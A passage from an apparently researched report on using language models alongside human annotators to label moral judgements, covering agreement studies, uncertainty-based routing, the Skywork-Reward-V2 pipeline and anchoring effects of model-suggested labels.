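The overlap between people and models was low, but for everyday cases it was about five-sixths as high as the overlap among people. The figure for people and models combines results from frontier models and weaker open ones, so the best models may have come closer to the figure for people. Two people usually give different reasons, so if a typical person and a typical model do too, that alone is poor evidence that the model has misunderstood the case.

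The direction of the differences is more informative. In everyday cases, respect made up 25.7% of the frontier models' choices and 18.4% of people's, while people cited truthfulness and promises more often. In the cases about excuses, people chose promise-keeping most often, at 26.9% of their choices, and the models chose it much less. If the models differed from people only at random, both groups would cite any given principle at about the same rate over many cases.

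People and frontier models also gave different reasons for their judgements of excuses. Annotators had to say whether an excuse was reasonable and then pick their main reason. People most often picked "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the models picked "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one example, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver answers that they don't have to because they stole the car. Every annotator rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong.

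Both descriptions fit, but the form allowed only one, which probably exaggerates the difference between the human and model answers. The human answer still seems better. Stealing a car is much worse than dodging a toll, but the excuse fails because the theft has no bearing on whether the driver has to pay. The models seem to have picked the worst act in the story instead of answering the question about the excuse.

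Annotators who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree once the facts change, which could affect how a model trained on their labels handles new cases. Machidon and colleagues did not train models on the human and machine labels, so whether differences in reasoning carry over to a trained model remains untested.

A model can often agree with people's verdicts and still give different reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority's verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's pattern of reasons was considerably further from people's. These comparisons cover the reasons annotators gave, which may not be what led to their verdicts.

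### Narrower reasons

The table shows that the frontier models, even though they came from three companies, chose the same principles in everyday cases much more consistently than people did. A project that replaced three people with three models would probably collect fewer distinct reasons for each case.

Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowness in the written explanations for their Reddit dilemmas. They sorted the values mentioned into 60 categories, and the ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations but only 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' total and 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing was inevitable, since the study compared a large crowd with repeated answers from ten models, and another model did the first stage of the sorting. Still, the gap is large, and it was wider on the dilemmas that divided people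 most.

Prompting can reduce the problem. When Russo and colleagues gave models a sample of values that people had raised in similar dilemmas, the models' alignment with people improved by 64.3% on the researchers' measure, and the diversity of the values the models mentioned rose by 13.1%. The method needs human explanations to draw on, so it extends human labelling more than it replaces it.

### Finding the facts that matter

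Most of the cases described so far state the morally relevant facts plainly. In a real conversation, an annotator would first have to notice those facts, such as a promise made in the middle of small talk. Researchers call this ability moral sensitivity.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in two experiments. The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model or person read a scenario, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and identified any missing information. In each experiment, nearly 600 members of the public then compared pairs of answers and said which was better at each step.

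The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Four of the six models did significantly better than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse at any step. The advantages were small. GPT-4o's lead on identifying features, the largest of any model, corresponds to assessors preferring its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. It also added answers from professional philosophers. This time Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, a reversal of their earlier result. Claude's answers won only about 41% of the time. The other three models and the philosophers did not differ significantly from lay people. No model was significantly worse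 at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion, which suggests that the main difficulty was noticing the right facts and judging their importance.

The researchers compared each model's first answer to a scenario with the best human answer, so the models were measured against some of the better lay annotators. This makes their success in the first experiment more impressive, and their failure in the second is weaker evidence against them. The two experiments also used different scenarios, so something other than the irrelevant details might have caused the reversal, and twelve scenarios are too few to rule that out.

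*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, addressed this weakness by testing models on the same cases with and without distractions. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios and had eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, list the relevant features of each. The models repeated the task after the researchers added irrelevant details, a short emotional story or an unrelated chat history. A separate model measured how similar the two lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical.

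The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed broadly the same. This is good evidence that newer models are harder to distract than the earlier experiment implied.

Stability doesn't show that the lists were right, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The measure could also miss a serious omission, because it averages the scores of each feature's closest match. Suppose a model first lists six features of the woman's case, and after a distraction it leaves out the promise, which is the decisive fact. If the other five features each match at 0.9 and the closest match for the promise scores only 0.6, the average is still 0.85, which would look like a typical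 stable result.

Morally irrelevant text can also change a model's verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. They tested three small models and GPT-4.1. On 500 situations from the Norm Bank, the stories changed the probabilities of the models' verdicts by averages of about 6 to 48 percentage points. In the worst case, unpleasant stories made the small model Gemma 3 4B much more likely to call an act wrong.

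The follow-up tested larger, newer models on the same stories and found that the lists of features remained stable. The two results are compatible, because a model could list the same considerations but weigh them differently after reading about a bad smell. People may have a similar weakness. Some psychology experiments have found that noise or pleasant smells affect how helpful people are, though critics dispute those findings. A labelling project can at least put each case in a separate prompt, so that an upsetting case does not influence the label on the next one.

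### Replacing one annotator or a whole panel

On this evidence, a leading model can do the work of a typical annotator in identifying named moral values in a text and in judging short cases where most people agree. Stronger models are now available, so these results may understate what models can do. For long, untidy accounts in which the crucial fact is easy to overlook, the evidence is encouraging but doesn't yet show that models pick out the right facts. A project can run formal tests on its own data before replacing any annotators.

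Replacing a whole panel with models is riskier. Three models will probably serve as well as three people if a dataset needs only a verdict on whether it was wrong to steal a car. But if the dataset is meant to record how far people disagree about the woman and her promise, the models are likely to make opinion look more settled than it is. The reasons need particular care in cases about promises and excuses, because a model can give the same verdict as the human majority while its reasons omit the promise that most concerned the people.

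## Dividing the work between people and machines

A project can divide labelling between people and a model if it can't afford to have people label everything and doesn't trust a model to replace them. Advocates of this approach, often called human-in-the-loop labelling, argue that people and models make up for each other's weaknesses. People can explain their labels, but they are slow and expensive, and a small group represents a narrow range of values. Models are fast and cheap and can cover far more situations, but nobody can see exactly why they produced a label. In a hybrid pipeline, a small number of human labels would guide a much larger number of machine ones.

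### The argument for a loop

Advocates propose a four-module loop for ethical AI. The project begins by asking a culturally varied public about a type of situation, such as broken promises. People then label a sample of the cases, and a model labels others by semi-supervised learning, which uses a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. In the third module, reinforcement learning improves the labelling model through rewards and penalties. The project then uses active learning to select the next cases for people to label, giving preference to varied cases and those on which the model is uncertain, and adding some at random. Labelling and training continue until the model's judgements come close to people's.

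The proposal rests on the hypotheses that a loop with only a small human sample can be about as accurate as a system trained entirely on human labels, and that it will be more accurate than one trained on machine labels alone.

The evidence advocates cite comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. MixMatch, a semi-supervised method from 2019, cut the error rate in classifying small photographs from 38% to 11% with 250 labelled images. A robot navigated better with human involvement, and a model for diagnosing pancreatic cancer was 15% less accurate without it. Even the photograph result doesn't show that a small sample of human labels is as good as a full set.

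Most moral questions have no established answers to check labels against, so a project could test only whether a loop of human and automated labelling reproduces a panel's verdicts at lower cost.

Semi-supervised learning also often assumes that a small change to an example won't change its correct label, and this assumption can fail in ethics. Many of its methods alter an unlabelled example slightly and train the model to give the same answer to both versions. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse when it is flipped, but adding "she phoned her friend" to the Saturday story might change the verdict.

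The proposal's aim of repeating the loop until people and models no longer disagree is also doubtful. That would be sensible in medical diagnosis, but in ethics it could mean pressing a thoughtful minority to give in. Advocates expect each system to suit only a particular community. They also concentrate on strict prohibitions, such as those against fraud, because they think fairness and happiness are too hard to quantify, but these prohibitions are where people are least likely to need the loop.

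The transparency of human labels does not automatically extend to the rest of the dataset. If people label 1,000 of 10,000 cases and explain every verdict, the reasons for the other 9,000 labels are no clearer than before. The benefit of involving people therefore depends heavily on which part of the work they do.

### By type of judgement

A project can give people and models different questions, as Constitutional AI did when people judged helpfulness and a model judged harmlessness.

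A model's ratings need to be tested separately on each question, because an average across questions could hide the ones it rates poorly. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined 265 cases in which programmers had asked ChatGPT for help, and compared a model's ratings of their prompts with people's on three qualities. The model agreed with people most consistently about how specific a prompt was. It scored prompts too low on how much context they supplied, and was inconsistent about whether they gave a way to check the answer. The researchers therefore recommend automating some of the ratings and keeping people involved in the others.

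A project labelling ethical judgements could similarly separate facts from verdicts. For the Saturday case, a model might record whether there was a promise and whether anyone suffered a loss, while people might judge whether the woman did wrong. The results for the dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs* suggest where to divide the work. Annotators agreed closely about what would benefit the person described but much less about which action was preferable, even though they had a description of the consequences. More facts about the consequences would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

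Close agreement among people gives the project a clear target to test a model against, though it doesn't show that the model can answer the question. People who give the verdict should still read the original case. If the model leaves a promise out of its list of facts, people who see only that list will be judging a different case.

### By the model's uncertainty

Some broken promises are harder to judge than others, so a project may also want to divide the cases within a single question between people and models. Artemova and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In active learning, people label the examples that should improve the model most. In routing, each item is assigned to a person or a model, often by keeping the model's label if its confidence is above a set threshold and having a person label the item otherwise.

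Different rules for picking uncertain examples can select different cases. Suppose a classifier gives the labels "wrong", "not wrong" and "cannot tell" probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 for a case about a promise, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for a case about a loan. The least confidence rule selects the loan case because its top probability is lower. The breaking ties rule selects the promise case because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller. Either rule will produce a sample with unusually many hard cases, so the human labels in it will not show how often people disagree in general.

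Routing works only if the model's uncertainty reveals where its labels are likely to be poor. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, tested two ways to measure uncertainty in GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They could simply ask it for a confidence score. Alternatively, they could put each question to it in seven differently worded prompts and calculate the entropy of the answers, which is a measure of how mixed they are:

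entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers that gave a particular label and the sum covers all the labels. If all seven prompts led to "wrong", the entropy would be 0. A split of five to two gives 0.60, and a split of four to three gives 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two labels.

The researchers sent the cases with the highest entropy to people and had the model label the rest. They then trained a small classifier on the combined labels. The table gives its F1 scores, out of 100, on three of the six tasks. None of these tasks involved a moral verdict, though the last two required more careful reading than sorting news by topic.

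| Task | All labels from people | 40% from the model, chosen at random | 40% from the model, chosen by entropy | All labels from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 88.2 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
| Stance on abortion in a tweet | 60.2 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Whether a conversation turns hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 54.1 |

Choosing items by entropy was usually better than choosing them at random. For news topics, machines could label some of the items without lowering the score, but for stance and hostility, every share of machine labels tested lowered it. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Li and colleagues also used human labels to test the classifier. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so they could probably label a larger share.

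The model's confidence scores were less dependable. It gave a score of 0.8 or higher to 94.3% of the news items, so the scores did little to separate easy cases from hard ones. When it judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, its labels agreed with people's labels less often when its confidence was higher. Repeating one prompt was also less useful than varying the wording, because the model mostly gave the same answer each time.

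Self-reported uncertainty has worked better elsewhere. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) found that it reduced the need for experts in labelling satellite images. But a model can be highly confident in a label that people would reject. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judged which of two stories was more like a third and gave most of its verdicts the highest confidence score. Human annotators disagreed with about 7% of those 69 verdicts. A project would have to check on its own cases whether a model's confidence is informative.

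A similar method can find preference labels that a model probably got wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs. If the supposedly better answer scores much lower than the other, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, and a person should check it. *RLTHF* reports matching the quality of fully human labelling with well under half the human effort. The method is better at finding scattered mistakes than consistent ones. If the language model always excused broken promises, the reward model would learn to excuse them too, and the method would be unlikely to flag those labels.

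### What routing leaves behind

Suppose a project has 10,000 cases. The model labels 8,000 of them with high confidence, and 5% of those labels differ from a human panel's. It labels the other 2,000 with low confidence, and 30% of those labels differ from the panel's.

| | Cases | Labels that differ from the panel's | After the panel labels the unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 8,000 | 400 | 400 |
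| Model unsure | 2,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 400 (4%) |

Sending the 2,000 low-confidence cases to the panel cuts disagreement from 10% to 4%. Sending 2,000 randomly chosen cases instead would change about 200 labels and cut disagreement only to 8%. Routing by confidence removes three times as much disagreement here for the same amount of human work, because the model's labels differ from the panel's more often when its confidence is low. If they differed equally often at high and low confidence, routing would be no better than choosing at random.

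The 4% figure also depends on having the whole panel judge each unsure case. To save money, the project might send each one to a single person instead. If that person differed from the panel on 20% of these hard cases, there would be another 400 disagreements, bringing the total back to 8%.

The 400 disagreements among the confident cases are the bigger worry, because nobody reviews them. They may also be concentrated in one subject. Suppose 500 of the 8,000 confident cases concern promises between friends, and 300 of the disagreements are among them. The labelling model would differ from the panel on 60% of the promise cases, compared with 5% of confident cases overall. A model trained on these labels could learn a mistaken rule about promises that looks consistent.

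A random audit can reveal this. If the panel also labels 400 randomly chosen confident cases, it should find about 20 disagreements. About 15 of these would be among the roughly 25 audited cases that concern promises, which is enough to show that the model has a problem with promises. The audit must include cases about which the model is completely confident, since routing never sends these to a person.

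### By expected disagreement among people

A model's confidence can be especially misleading on contested cases. When Russo and colleagues gave models dilemmas that divided people, even the best models often settled on one verdict. Sending people only the cases where the model is uncertain would leave many of those dilemmas with the model, which would record them as settled. The alternative is to predict which cases will divide people and give those to a panel, even if the model's confidence is high.

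Disagreement between models is one promising guide to dividing the work. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each study, and 13 models and 165 crowdworkers followed the same instructions. The models disagreed with one another more on texts that the researchers also disagreed about. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves, while the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less often.

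Nakamura and colleagues recommend first labelling a small random sample by hand and fixing anything unclear in the instructions. They then recommend checking that the chosen models can follow the instructions, and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. In their test, clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models.

Clearer instructions would help with ethical labels up to a point. Some annotators might take "wrong" to mean that the woman owes her friend an apology, and others that she should have driven past the stranger. The project can fix this by asking the two questions separately. If people still disagree about whether she should have driven past, the instructions could produce agreement only by telling annotators which answer to give.

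Other evidence suggests that models would miss many contested cases. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research on several tasks, finding that models generally struggled to predict human disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that on contested tasks, such as detecting hate speech, models tend to agree with one another more than people do, and so can hide differences that matter. Russo and colleagues also asked models to answer as people of particular ages and genders. The spread of these verdicts was slightly further from people's than the spread of those the GPT models gave without roles.

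These findings are compatible with those of Nakamura and colleagues, because disagreement between models can be a good sign that a case is contested even though agreement is a poor sign that it isn't. Contested cases may also be harder to detect among moral dilemmas than among political texts, because models trained on similar data can share a view that many people reject.

A project can also look for disagreement by having two people label each case and adding more labellers only if the first two differ. This can miss contested cases, because two randomly chosen people will agree half the time even if the public is evenly divided.

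Contested cases need labels from more than one person. A project with 2,000 human labels to assign could collect one label on each of 2,000 cases or five on each of 400. One label per case would correct more of the model's mistakes on questions with a generally accepted answer. Five per case would better record how people divide over contested cases, because a single label would only replace the model's overconfident verdict with one person's.

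### By stakes

A project may want people to label the cases in which a bad judgement would do the most harm. In terms of cost alone, a human label is worth buying when

(model's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > extra cost of the human label.

Suppose a human label costs a dollar more than a machine one. If an error about table manners costs $5 and the model's error rate is 10 percentage points higher than a person's, the human label saves only 50 cents on average. If an error about how to respond to a suicidal user costs $1,000, the human label saves $10 on average even when the model's error rate is only one percentage point higher, so a person should label the case. The dollar figures are invented, and real harms are much harder to price, but the formula shows why a project might have people label cases even when the model is fairly confident about them.

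Under the formula, a human label is also never worth paying for if the model makes fewer errors than a person, no matter how serious the case is. The argument for using people would then have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as that those affected should have a say in the decision, or that someone needs to be accountable for it. These are good reasons to involve people in setting the standards for serious cases, but they don't show that people must label every such case.

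Experiments on organ allocation suggest that models can't be relied on to notice when they should hand over a serious decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models' and people's decisions about who should receive a kidney. The models often matched the majority in clear cases but diverged sharply in contested ones, and they tended to give a single recommendation even where people stayed divided. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express indecision more often, but they still did not reliably learn when indecision was appropriate. The project's organisers should therefore set the rules about stakes rather than leave the labelling model to judge when to ask for help.

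The organisers should probably set those rules by subject. A single label usually changes a trained model very little, but a consistent mistake across hundreds of labels can have a large effect. A project might have people label every case that involves self-harm, and use the model's uncertainty to decide which cases about ordinary courtesy they should also label.

### Gold and silver labels

The company Skywork AI combined most of these ideas in a pipeline for training reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public sources, many with unreliable labels, and selected 26 million for training. These are general preferences about chatbot answers, not ethical labels. Information requests and coding made up more than 70% of the data, and requests for advice about 11%.

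Models first describe each pair of answers. They record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and guidance for choosing between the two. People then label some of the pairs, checking and correcting the descriptions as they go. Their verified labels are called gold labels. Language models use gold examples as a guide to produce the much more numerous silver labels.

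The work proceeds in eight rounds. In each one, a reward model learns from the silver labels and takes a test on the gold ones. The pipeline then searches a pool of pairs with unverified labels for ones that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

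The pipeline adds eight new pairs for each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. It adds four for a gold pair that the model gets right with a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability is 0.9. For each new pair, the pipeline finds similar gold examples and puts them in the prompt. Several language models each label the pair several times, and the pipeline combines their answers into a silver label.

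If the reward model wrongly favoured flattering answers to questions about broken promises, this search would bring in more pairs about promises. It is a form of active learning, except that language models label most of the retrieved pairs. The pipeline can only search for weaknesses that the gold examples reveal.

After these rounds, the process is automated. The researchers train a second reward model on the gold labels alone. The pipeline keeps an existing label if this model agrees with it and so does either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the language models. In one experiment, the researchers also added the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed, which improved the results further.

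### How much the people added

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the pipeline mattered by running ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time. They measured each reward model by its average score out of 100 on several public tests. In the first round, the score rose by only 0.1 points when language models checked the labels without human guidance, compared with 2.3 points when people checked them. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points, so a modest number of human labels also made the machine labels more useful.

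A separate experiment compared ways of organising the human work, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also saw the models' descriptions of each pair. It rose by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which let annotators use search engines and language models and gave them detailed rules for doing so.

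Human judgement alone was only 0.4 points better than the models' unaided checking, and that gain may be noise, because the sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit in the 2.3-point result came from giving people better information and tools, including AI tools. The gold labels are therefore partly a product of machines, and annotators who see a model's opinion first may be anchored by it.

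A longer test gives stronger evidence for human guidance. After eight rounds, a version of the pipeline that used only language models and the reward model scored 74.2, while the version with human guidance scored 79.0. With reversed labels added, the scores were 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it. The researchers couldn't afford to use the strongest models of the time for all the automatic labelling, and newer models might narrow the gap.

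They also relabelled the gold pairs under four different arrangements and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

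Combining people and language models looks best, but the comparison favoured this approach because people had used language models to produce the original labels. For subjective pairs, adding people to the language models raised agreement by 14 points, while adding language models to people raised it by only one point. This fits the idea that people are most useful where a question has no checkable answer.

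The researchers also had people check a random sample of the automatic stage's labels. People agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Filtering with two of the company's older reward models did much worse, at 71% and 60%. The automatic stage was good, but if the 86% rate held for a million kept labels, people would still disagree with about 140,000 of them.

### Adapting the pipeline to ethical labels

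Skywork's pipeline mostly avoided the cases that make ethical labelling difficult. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, and only 6.2% were highly controversial. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. This makes sense for questions about code or history. In an ethical dataset, the same approach could remove the two answers to the woman who broke her promise, one reassuring her and the other suggesting an apology, because careful annotators might find both defensible.

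The search for errors would also need to change. If the reward model's output conflicts with a gold label about a historical date, the output is probably wrong, but if the label is about a promise, the output may reflect a view that a third of the public holds. The search would then collect similar cases, and training on them would remove that view from the model. Reversing discarded labels carries the same risk, since some of them may record a minority's considered judgement.

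Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may be unable to represent conflicting ones. In early experiments, they found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. An ethical version of the pipeline that kept the contested pairs would therefore also need several gold labels for each pair and a record of how the annotators divided, so that the reward model could learn the disagreement.

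## What happens when people review machine suggestions

Annotators in a hybrid pipeline often start from a label that a model has proposed, which they can accept or change. Researchers call this pre-annotation. It is meant to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement, which assumes that the person still judges independently. If a model labels a broken promise "wrong" and a reviewer clicks "accept", the record shows that a person approved the label, but not whether they would have chosen it without the suggestion.

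People who see a machine's suggestion before making their own judgement may anchor on it, meaning that their judgement shifts towards the suggestion. Anchoring is especially likely when the suggestion is plausible, as both answers to a contested moral question usually are.

### An experiment with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the assumption in a preregistered experiment, with their hypotheses recorded in advance. Their 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations. In one dataset, New Yorkers talked about the pandemic and their vaccine decisions. In the other, people in Boston discussed local problems such as housing. The labels were themes, such as "getting back to normal" as a motive for vaccination. Detecting these themes is subjective, and unaided annotators often disagreed,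 though the task does not involve ethical judgement.

Five people labelled each of 200 New York quotes, choosing from 20 themes. One group worked without help, and three others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with the Boston quotes.

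The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest figure for unanimity, 38%, came from the group that saw pre-highlighted labels.

Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They did about as well as the others on test questions with widely agreed answers, so their confidence is poor evidence that the labels improved. Their similar performance also suggests that they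 were still reading the quotes.

### Grading a model against labels it influenced

The suggestions also changed how good the models appeared to be. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

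which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both quantities are high. In this invented example, a model marks one theme in 20 quotes, and its labels are the same in both columns.

| | People label alone | People review the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the model marks | 20 | 20 |
| Quotes people mark | 10 | 18 |
| Quotes both mark | 7 | 15 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.83 |
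| F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The two F1 scores match GPT-4's averages in the experiment, which were 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The scores rose because the annotators' labels moved closer to the models' suggestions, not because the models improved.

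A project that treats reviewed labels as its gold standard can easily, if inadvertently, grade a model against labels that the model influenced. Testing a different model may not solve the problem. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) more closely than either matched those of unaided people, so labels influenced by one model would probably inflate the other's score too.

### Inflated agreement and lost minority views

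Shared suggestions also raise inter-annotator agreement. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias in the Loop* that studies reporting good results from pre-annotation often rely on agreement statistics, which can overstate quality when all the annotators have seen the same suggestions.

Kappa's correction for chance doesn't remove this effect. Suppose two annotators are completely undecided about a set of promise cases, so without help each would label them by coin toss and their kappa would be 0. A model then suggests "wrong" for half the cases and "not wrong" for the rest. If each annotator independently accepts the suggestion 60% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, each gives the suggested label in 80% of cases. They agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, and kappa rises to 0.36. That is about as high as the agreement on which action was preferable in *Moral Safety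 in LLMs*, although these two annotators have no moral view in common.

Anchoring can also hide a minority view. Suppose 40% of people would excuse the woman for helping the stranger, but half of those people accept the suggestion "wrong". The recorded share who excuse her falls to 20%. A panel of five people chosen at random would then condemn her unanimously 33% of the time, compared with 8% without the suggestion. The chance of a majority excusing her would fall from 32% to 6%. A soft label would also be misleading, because it would reflect the 20% share instead of the original 40%.

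Schroeder and colleagues found a similar distortion in the labelling of quotes about vaccines. When annotators worked alone, a majority marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive in only four quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motives. With GPT-4's suggestions, the number rose to 19, and the motive tied for second. A health department that used the assisted labels could have drawn a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

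### Persuasion or anchoring

Perhaps the annotators changed their labels because the suggestions were better. Crowdworkers who skim a quote can miss a theme that a model catches. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which concerns what a text reveals about its speaker, an expert reviewed cases where people and a model had disagreed, and the model was right in several of them. For instance, annotators had overlooked that someone who complains in Italian that a dish doesn't look vegetarian is probably a vegetarian.

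Schroeder and colleagues' results don't show whether reviewers accepted the suggested labels because they were correct or because of anchoring, since nobody established which labels were correct. Unanimous acceptance was most common when the interface highlighted the labels in advance. This points towards anchoring, because highlighting a label gives no reason to think it correct.

Random suggestions would provide a better test because they contain no information about the item being judged. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that grade answers by showing them an earlier score chosen at random. These scores still influenced the models' judgements, so replacing the human reviewer with a second model would not remove the problem.

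For the Saturday case, a project could again split annotators at random, showing "wrong" to half of them and "not wrong" to the other half. If the two groups' verdicts differed by more than chance would produce, the suggestions must have caused the difference. The project could then add a reason to each suggestion. If suggestions without reasons influenced people as much as suggestions with good reasons, the reasons were probably not what changed their minds.

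In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas and a week later discussed them with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules and the other from utilitarianism. Each group's judgements moved towards the principles its version used. Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas alone, the groups still differed, though by less than before. This lasting difference is further evidence of persuasion. Some participants may have been remembering their earlier answers, but momentary anchoring is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

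However, the two models had persuaded people in opposite directions, so a lasting change doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved. Persuasion is also a problem for a project that wants to record what the public thinks. If one model gives every annotator the same argument, the labels will show how people respond to that argument rather than what they thought before reading it.

### A model inside a moral rating task

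*MM-SCALE* uses a model more cautiously to collect moral ratings. For each action and image, the model predicts a rating from 1 to 5, but the annotator rates first and the model can't overwrite that rating. If the two ratings differ by at least one point, the interface prompts the annotator to confirm theirs. Otherwise, it prompts the annotator to suggest another action for the same image.

Reviewing the model's suggestions seems to have had little direct effect on the ratings. Annotators who disagreed with the model usually kept their original answer. They rechecked their ratings for 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios and changed them in 366, which is 6.9% of the rechecked scenarios and 1.7% of the total.

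The procedure is still lopsided, because it asks only people who disagree with the model to reconsider. A careless rating that matches the prediction goes unchecked. Sending the same request to some people who agreed with the model would show how many ratings change merely because someone asks.

The researchers also checked the benchmark's results without the reconfirmed examples. The models' scores changed by less than 0.01 on NDCG@5, a measure of how well a model ranks the most acceptable actions at the top. This is only mild reassurance, because NDCG@5 barely separates the models, and a change in the labels could easily have little effect on it. All six models scored between about 0.93 and 0.95, yet when people clearly preferred one of two actions in the same setting, the models picked that action only 53% to 62% of the time.

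The model may have had more influence over which cases entered the dataset. Annotators suggested new actions when their ratings were close to the model's predictions, so a different model would have prompted suggestions at different points. The researchers acknowledge that they did not repeat the process with another model to find out how much this mattered.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

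*WhoSaidIt* likewise revealed the model's output only after annotators had made their own judgement. Keeping the answers from before and after the reveal lets organisers measure how often people change their minds. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students examine 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. In one of two sessions, the students recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in 243 of 2,550 judgements, or about 10%.

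According to the dataset's original labels, 184 of these changes were improvements and 59 were mistakes. But a radiologist and two trainees, who examined the 50 images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers, concluded that 23 were too ambiguous to classify. The students' accuracy against the original labels had risen by 7.7 percentage points on those 23 images and by only 2.5 points on the others. The AI had been trained on labels from the same public collection, so it seems to have steered students towards the collection's conventions on the ambiguous images. The three reviewers often disagreed with one another, so their judgements are not a perfect standard either.

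The same thing could happen with ethical labels. If reviewers follow the suggestions of a model trained on an existing dataset, their labels will match that dataset better, and this will look like an improvement. On contested cases, they may only be adopting the views of the people who labelled the original data.

No group in the study saw the AI's answer first, so the results don't show how much judging first reduces anchoring. Judging first does let a labelling project record every change annotators make after seeing the AI's answer. The project can keep the first verdict as the independent human label and store the revised one separately. This saves little work, because the annotator still has to judge every case from scratch.

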